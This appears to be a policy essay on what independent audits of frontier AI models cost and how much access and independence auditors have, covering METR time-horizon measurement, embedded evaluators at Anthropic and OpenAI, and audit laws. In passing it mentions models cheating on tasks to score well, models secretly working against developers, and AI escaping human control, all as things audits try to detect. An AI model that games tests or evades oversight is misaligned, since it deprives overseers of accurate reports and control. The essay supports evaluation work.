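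Staff time might add $24,000 if three people spend two weeks on the audit at the same hourly rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes an example of this work. Staff first try the model on a small practice set and choose the software that gives it tools and manages its steps. They then launch six runs for each task, about 1,000 in total. The runs should take a day, but the infrastructure often breaks, or a task needs fixing. Afterward, programs and people look for runs in which the model got a good score by cheating, and several reviewers check the suspicious ones. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

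An auditor can reuse the results of the human comparison for other models. If the same results serve for 20 models, their cost per audit falls from $480,000 to $24,000, about the same as the cost of the tokens. But once models can do nearly all the tasks, the auditor needs new ones, and people have to attempt those too.

### When the tasks take people days

METR's best-known measure depends on such comparisons. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined a model's time horizon as the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a human expert. They paid experts to do software tasks and timed them. Then they fitted a curve to each model's results, which can be written as

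P = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

*P* is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes people time *t*. Fitting the curve gives its steepness *b* and the time horizon *h*, which is the value of *t* at which *P* is one half. To estimate *h* accurately, the testers need tasks both shorter and longer than *h*, including many that the model fails.

OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes in 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, reached 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). By then METR was running out of long tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks behind the original measurements took contractors 8 hours or less.

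*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra wrote that METR's suite had few very long tasks, and that the human times for those were more often guessed than measured. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Running the same tasks more times wouldn't help much with this, even if the runs were cheap, because the missing information is about longer tasks and how long people take to do them. A commenter on the LessWrong post *You're gonna need a bigger boat* wrote that the human comparisons for two of the task sets METR uses took several researcher-years and were still incomplete.

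Correcting the human completion times could raise or lower models' time horizons. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting for noise in these times could lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though the right correction might be anywhere from nothing to 60%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of the data, found that counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were all too long or all too short by the typical difference between one person's time and another's, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3.

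The speed of progress is much more certain. The doubling time for horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, although it remains untested whether METR biased the result by hiring stronger people for the harder tasks. So METR can tell fairly well how fast models are improving, but less well what the best one can do today, which a regulator would need to know to act at a fixed level of ability. Cotra reports that horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, a factor of 2.3 is about eight months of progress.

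METR updated its measurements on November 20, 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents tests of abilities that could speed up AI research itself, and its full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". The new tests include more open-ended work and tasks estimated to take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review.

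In the example above, replacing the 8-hour tasks with ones that take a 40-hour week raises the cost of paying people to do them from $480,000 to $2.4 million. Month-long tasks of 160 hours would cost $9.6 million and together take 48 years of work. An auditor could use fewer tasks, hire one person for each instead of three, or ask experts to guess how long each task takes, but all of these make the result less certain. If tasks have to lengthen as fast as models' time horizons grow, the cost of paying people will more than triple each year.

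Open-ended tasks add to the expense because a program can't score them. In one of METR's new tests, models designed evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers judged the designs and found none useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Human judges must assess each model's new work, so an auditor can't spread the cost of judging over many audits, as it can with the cost of measuring human completion times. If judging takes an hour for each of the 1,000 runs in the example, it adds $100,000 to every audit. The two results suggest that models were still poor at this kind of judgment in November 2026, and an auditor that used an AI judge would still need people to check how well it judged.

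### Models that anyone can download

Auditors can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission or help. They can examine its internal calculations, retrain it to see how easily its refusals disappear, and keep a fixed copy so that others can repeat the test. Few developers of closed models let outsiders do any of this. Open-weight models also tend to be cheap to use through a commercial provider.

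A provider may not be good enough for an audit, though. METR looks for one that runs the model correctly and reliably and doesn't keep any of the text it processes, because METR's tasks are private and a leak into training data would spoil them. An auditor that can't find such a provider, or that wants to study the model's internal calculations, has to run the model on hardware it controls.

An auditor needs many chips to run the largest models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1,400 GB when stored at 4 bits each, so the weights alone need 18 H100s with 80 GB each. Since these chips usually come in servers of eight, the auditor would need three servers, or 24 chips. Renting them for two weeks at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $16,000. Buying them would cost about $750,000 at the 2025 price given by Scher and colleagues. A single server of eight newer B300s,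 with 288 GB each, would also have enough memory.

A slower machine can hold a smaller model but may take too long to audit it. The $10,000 server that runs DeepSeek-V3 at nearly 20 tokens a second would need more than three years to process the 2 billion tokens in the example audit. The server can read text faster than it writes and can store text that recurs, so the audit would take less time than that, but probably still far too long for a new model.

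Retraining all of a model's parameters takes even more hardware than running it. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, Kimi K3 would need 44,800 GB of memory, or 560 H100s. Methods that train only a small number of added parameters can remove a model's refusals with far fewer chips, but they may not reveal everything the model could do if a wealthier group retrained all of it.

### What auditors can afford

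The illustrative audit costs about $524,000 for tokens, human comparison and staff. That is a small expense for a frontier developer, equal to about 0.5% of the estimated $110 million cost of GPT-5's final training run and about 0.05% of the cost of the research compute behind a run of that size.

The $524,000 could exceed a university group's budget for a whole research project. The group could much more easily afford the $20,000 for tokens or the $800 for the eight agent benchmarks. Universities can therefore do a good deal of useful testing, especially on smaller models and with tasks for which someone else has already measured human completion times. They are much less able to create the long, difficult tasks needed to test the newest models.

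Gundlach and colleagues say that high costs have led to the rise of private firms such as Artificial Analysis, which have enough capital to test many models. These firms share some results but hide other information, or make it hard to get, including past prices and the cost of their tests. The team recommends that all evaluators publish what their tests cost, since a higher score may just mean the testers spent more.

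METR gets some of its compute from the companies whose models it tests. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as having provided access and tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. A fall in token prices may therefore save METR little money. Because its capacity is limited, METR does not cover every model. In May 2026, it had no published time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

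Governments can spend more. In 2023, Britain put an initial £100 million into what became the UK AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced models. That would pay for more than 200 audits like the one in the example, but it is only slightly more than the estimated cost of GPT-5's final training run. The difference in hardware is far greater, since the 24 H100s that could hold Kimi K3 have about 0.002% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

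An auditor can test a finished model with far less compute than a developer uses, but it needs people who understand the newest systems and has to compete with the developers to hire them. The $480,000 for human comparison would pay a junior researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic for less than a year and a half. A public body could pay for difficult tasks and human comparisons once and share them with many auditors, which would help universities most. But each additional group that holds the tasks makes a leak more likely, and after a leak someone would have to pay for new tasks.

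## What access and independence auditors have

An auditor needs the developer's permission to test a private model or read private training records, and the developer usually sets conditions in return. This is true even if the auditor has enough money for tokens and staff, so cheaper compute doesn't change it.

### What each level of access can answer

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) describes three kinds of access an auditor can have. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights (its parameters) and internal calculations. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about the model, such as its training data, its code and the developer's own test results. Most audits of leading models at the time were black-box, and the paper argues that such audits can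 mislead and reveal little about why a model fails.

A finer division has six levels:

| Access | What an auditor can find out | What stays hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public interface | Whether customers can get harmful answers | What the model could do without its safeguards |
| Interface with safeguards off | What the model can do for someone who gets around the safeguards | Why it behaves as it does |
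| Visible reasoning | Whether it plans to cheat or suspects a test | Reasoning it doesn't write down |
| Weights | Whether retraining brings out hidden abilities | How the developer trained it |
| Training records | What the training rewarded and how much compute it took | How staff use the model |
| Staff inside the company | What unreleased models exist and whether the company follows its own rules | Whatever the company doesn't show them |

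An auditor can have one level of access without having the levels above it in the table. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, but usually not its training records. An evaluator inside a company may be able to read a model's reasoning without getting its weights.

Testing outputs alone has a statistical limit. Suppose an auditor sends a model 10,000 prompts and gets no dangerous answers. If the true rate of dangerous answers is *p*, the chance of seeing none is

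(1 − p)^10,000

This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 in 10,000, so the auditor can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 0.03%. A service that answers 100 million similar prompts a day could still give up to 30,000 dangerous answers in that time. Cheaper compute would let the auditor run more prompts, and ten times as many would lower the limit tenfold. But the calculation assumes that the test prompts resemble real ones and that the model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use, and more prompts won't help if either assumption is false.

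When a model refuses a question, the auditor learns that the safeguards worked on that wording, but not whether the model could answer without them. To find out, the auditor needs a "helpful-only" version, which the developer hasn't trained to refuse. Access to this version matters most for abilities that become dangerous once they reach a fixed level, because someone who stole the weights could remove the refusals.

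An auditor who has a model's weights can calculate which changes to a prompt would make a harmful answer more likely, instead of guessing. The auditor can also retrain the model on a few examples of a task. If the model's score on that task then jumps, it probably already had most of the ability but wasn't showing it.

Even with the weights, an auditor can't tell whether a model crossed a legal compute threshold, because the weights show the number of parameters but not the number of training tokens. The auditor needs the training records to find the number of tokens.

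### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models before release. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning.

In September 2026, Anthropic promised outside evaluators "employee-like" access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same on September 12, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

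Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work, and likened its members to the examiners that regulators station in large banks. The six-person team uses Anthropic's equipment, offices and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto the team's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

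On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce evaluate AI models, and Goodfire studies the models' internal calculations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give more detail about each group's terms.

| Group | What it examines at OpenAI | Main access | A limit on the work |
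| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model, training and monitoring records | The first phase focuses on that one run |
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, training data, flagged behavior, staff | It can't freely publish what staff say |
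| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, raw reasoning, test transcripts | It can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Models' internal calculations during training | Model internals | Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. To publish something it learned from an employee, it must either establish the fact independently or get OpenAI to confirm it formally. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. It can also ask for a delay in publication.

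Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks from early December. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and it decides whether to grant their requests for further access. Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI declined. The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes.

These terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers criticized the program for this reason. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements because nobody had forced OpenAI to make them, but thought Goodfire's looked much like contract work. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's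 complaint that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. The narrower pilot may leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it.

### Who pays and who supplies the compute

METR is funded by donations and a small contract with the EU's AI Office. It has never accepted funding from AI companies and turns down donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses large numbers of free tokens from the companies. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot either, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides devices and desks. OpenAI also supplies the compute for Apollo's tests.

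Access to an unreleased model is worth much more to an auditor than the free compute. The developer doesn't sell the model and normally runs it only on machines it controls, so even an auditor with a large grant couldn't buy time on it.

### What one company withheld

The most detailed result so far from this kind of access is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the work, which took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

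METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a multiple near 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have been surprising. Scores on Anthropic's in-house capability index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but the figure was 1.4 when METR included other developers' models in the analysis. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

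Readers can't check most of this reasoning. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to interpret it. An outside scientist might have read it differently, so the redactions matter more here than they would for a simple measurement.

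Earlier reviews had lost less to redaction. METR's spring report on the four companies had no redactions important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review, but Anthropic removed nothing. However, the reviewers had seen only the company's internal version of the report, and a company will want to remove more when an evaluator has seen more of its secrets.

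In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues against relying on evaluators' judgment alone. She writes that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so an auditor often has no precise claim to verify. She therefore wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that rival companies could copy safety practices that work, outside scientists could join the debate, and readers could tell a rigorous evaluator from an overly friendly one.

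Her proposal conflicts with efforts to slow the spread of efficient training methods. Details of how a company trains its models may be the best evidence about the models' risks, but they may also help a small lab train a similar model with less compute. Evaluators could give the full evidence to a government body and publish only the less sensitive parts, but outside scientists would still have to trust someone else's judgment.

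### Whether a dependent auditor can be independent

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for financial auditors. Gyges also rejects the comparison with bank examiners, because a bank can't send its examiners away.

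An auditor's dependence on the company it audits can weaken the audit even if everyone is honest. The company chooses the evaluator and decides which models and records to show. If OpenAI lets METR study one training run, METR may do that work perfectly and still miss a problem in another. An evaluator that wants to be invited back also has a reason to phrase its findings gently, even if no one asks it to.

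The case for accepting these terms is that outsiders can't otherwise see unreleased models. Companies use such models internally, sometimes for months, before selling them. In November 2026 Anthropic had an internal model that scored well above its best released one. An auditor who refused all conditions would have to wait for the release, by which time some harm might already have happened.

Evaluators have also been willing to criticize the companies they evaluate. METR disclosed Anthropic's redactions, and Apollo complained about OpenAI's limits while still working with the company. After reviewing part of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) expected the company to change the public version. These cases are good evidence that evaluators will speak up about their working conditions, but weaker evidence that they would publish a finding that might delay a major release, because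 none of the cases had that much at stake.

### What the law requires

No American law in force requires a frontier developer to undergo an independent audit. Illinois has passed one, but its audit duty begins in 2028. METR (2026) compares the main laws:

| Law | Outside assessment | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, through its Code of Practice | Independent evaluators for each new frontier model, then at least every six months for the most capable | In force, with enforcement since August 2026 |
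| Illinois SB 315 | A yearly audit of whether the developer follows the law | Audits start in January 2028 |
| California SB 53 | None, but developers must disclose how far outside evaluators took part | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | None, with similar disclosure | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The EU's code is one way to comply with the AI Act, and companies that haven't signed it, such as Meta, must show compliance by other means. Signatories can skip the outside evaluation if a new model is about as safe as an earlier one. The code is unusually specific about access, and recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days before release and enough compute and staff. Evaluators may also get helpful-only versions of the model, its raw reasoning and internal calculations, and information about its training data, but only as far as is appropriate and compatible with the model's security.

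Illinois gives auditors firmer rights but a narrower job. According to Wilson Sonsini, the developer must provide everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of documents it has published. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee can't depend on the findings. But the auditor checks only whether the developer wrote, published and followed its safety framework. METR points out that the law doesn't require the auditor to assess whether the models are safe.

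Developers may be guarded with such auditors. The law firm Cooley (2026) warns its clients that audit findings could become evidence in investigations and lawsuits, and suggests they review which documents legal privilege protects.

New York's legislature had also passed an audit requirement. Lawmakers dropped it after months of negotiation that industry heavily influenced, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

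### Ways to make auditors less dependent

Governments could give auditors public compute. This would help universities most with open-weight models, which they could retrain and examine internally without asking permission. A grant could also pay for tokens on closed models that are already on sale, but it wouldn't give auditors access to models that companies keep private.

A state testing body has its own budget and can handle secrets, but it also needs a legal right to access models. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act gives the AI Office that right. The office can evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's documents aren't enough to determine compliance. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts to do the evaluation.

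Common standards would make audits easier to compare. Transluce plans to report its working conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for the minimum conditions an evaluator needs. Such a standard helps readers see how free the evaluator was, but it can't make a company agree to better terms. The unsettled science Cotra describes also limits what standards can cover for now, since auditors can agree on how to report redactions sooner than on how to prove a model safe.

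Licensing would give auditors some protection from the companies they examine. DLA Piper (2026) describes a draft federal bill that would require large developers to hire a verification organization licensed and overseen by the government. A developer could replace an auditor it disliked, but only with another licensed one. Auditors competing for customers would still have a reason to be lenient, which a regulator could avoid by assigning auditors to developers. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing verification organizations.

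The SAFE AI Act, the discussion draft that Hashim and colleagues compared with its two rivals in Congress, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. This arrangement comes closest to the bank examiners in Anthropic's comparison, because the companies couldn't end it. The government would have to recruit people whom frontier developers pay very well, and its evaluators might publish even less than METR does if officials classified their findings. Most of the draft would take effect 18 months after passage, so the voluntary agreements will have to serve until at least mid-2028 even if Congress passes it soon.

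### When many small labs can train strong models

All of these arrangements suit a field with a handful of leading developers, but as training gets cheaper, a hundred companies might be able to match last year's best model.

METR's assessment of Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks. Assessing 100 companies a year this way would take about 2,700 person-weeks, or roughly 60 people working full time. Apollo's pilot uses two person-years, so 100 assessments a year on that scale would need 200 people. These figures would be lower for small labs, which have less to examine, but the evaluators would still need skills that few people have. Hosting six evaluators hardly matters to Anthropic, but it would be harder for a company with 30 staff, where they would be a sixth of the people in the office.

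Small labs also have less reason to let auditors in. Anthropic and OpenAI made public pledges, and Anthropic signed a White House accord promising to work with outside evaluators. A lab that competes through a cheaper training method may consider that method its most valuable secret, and the evaluators may also work inside its largest rivals. Illinois doesn't require audits of developers with less than $500 million in revenue, and the EU's code covers a model below 10^25 FLOP only if the Commission designates it.

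How much outsiders can learn about a model depends on how the lab uses it. If the lab publishes the weights, anyone can test the model thoroughly, but by then nobody can recall the copies. If it sells access, auditors can test the model through the public interface. Falling token prices would make it affordable to give every model sold this way a short automated test. In Europe, the AI Office could then use its Article 92 powers to demand deeper access to those that score high on dangerous tasks. This screening would not cover models that labs keep to themselves.
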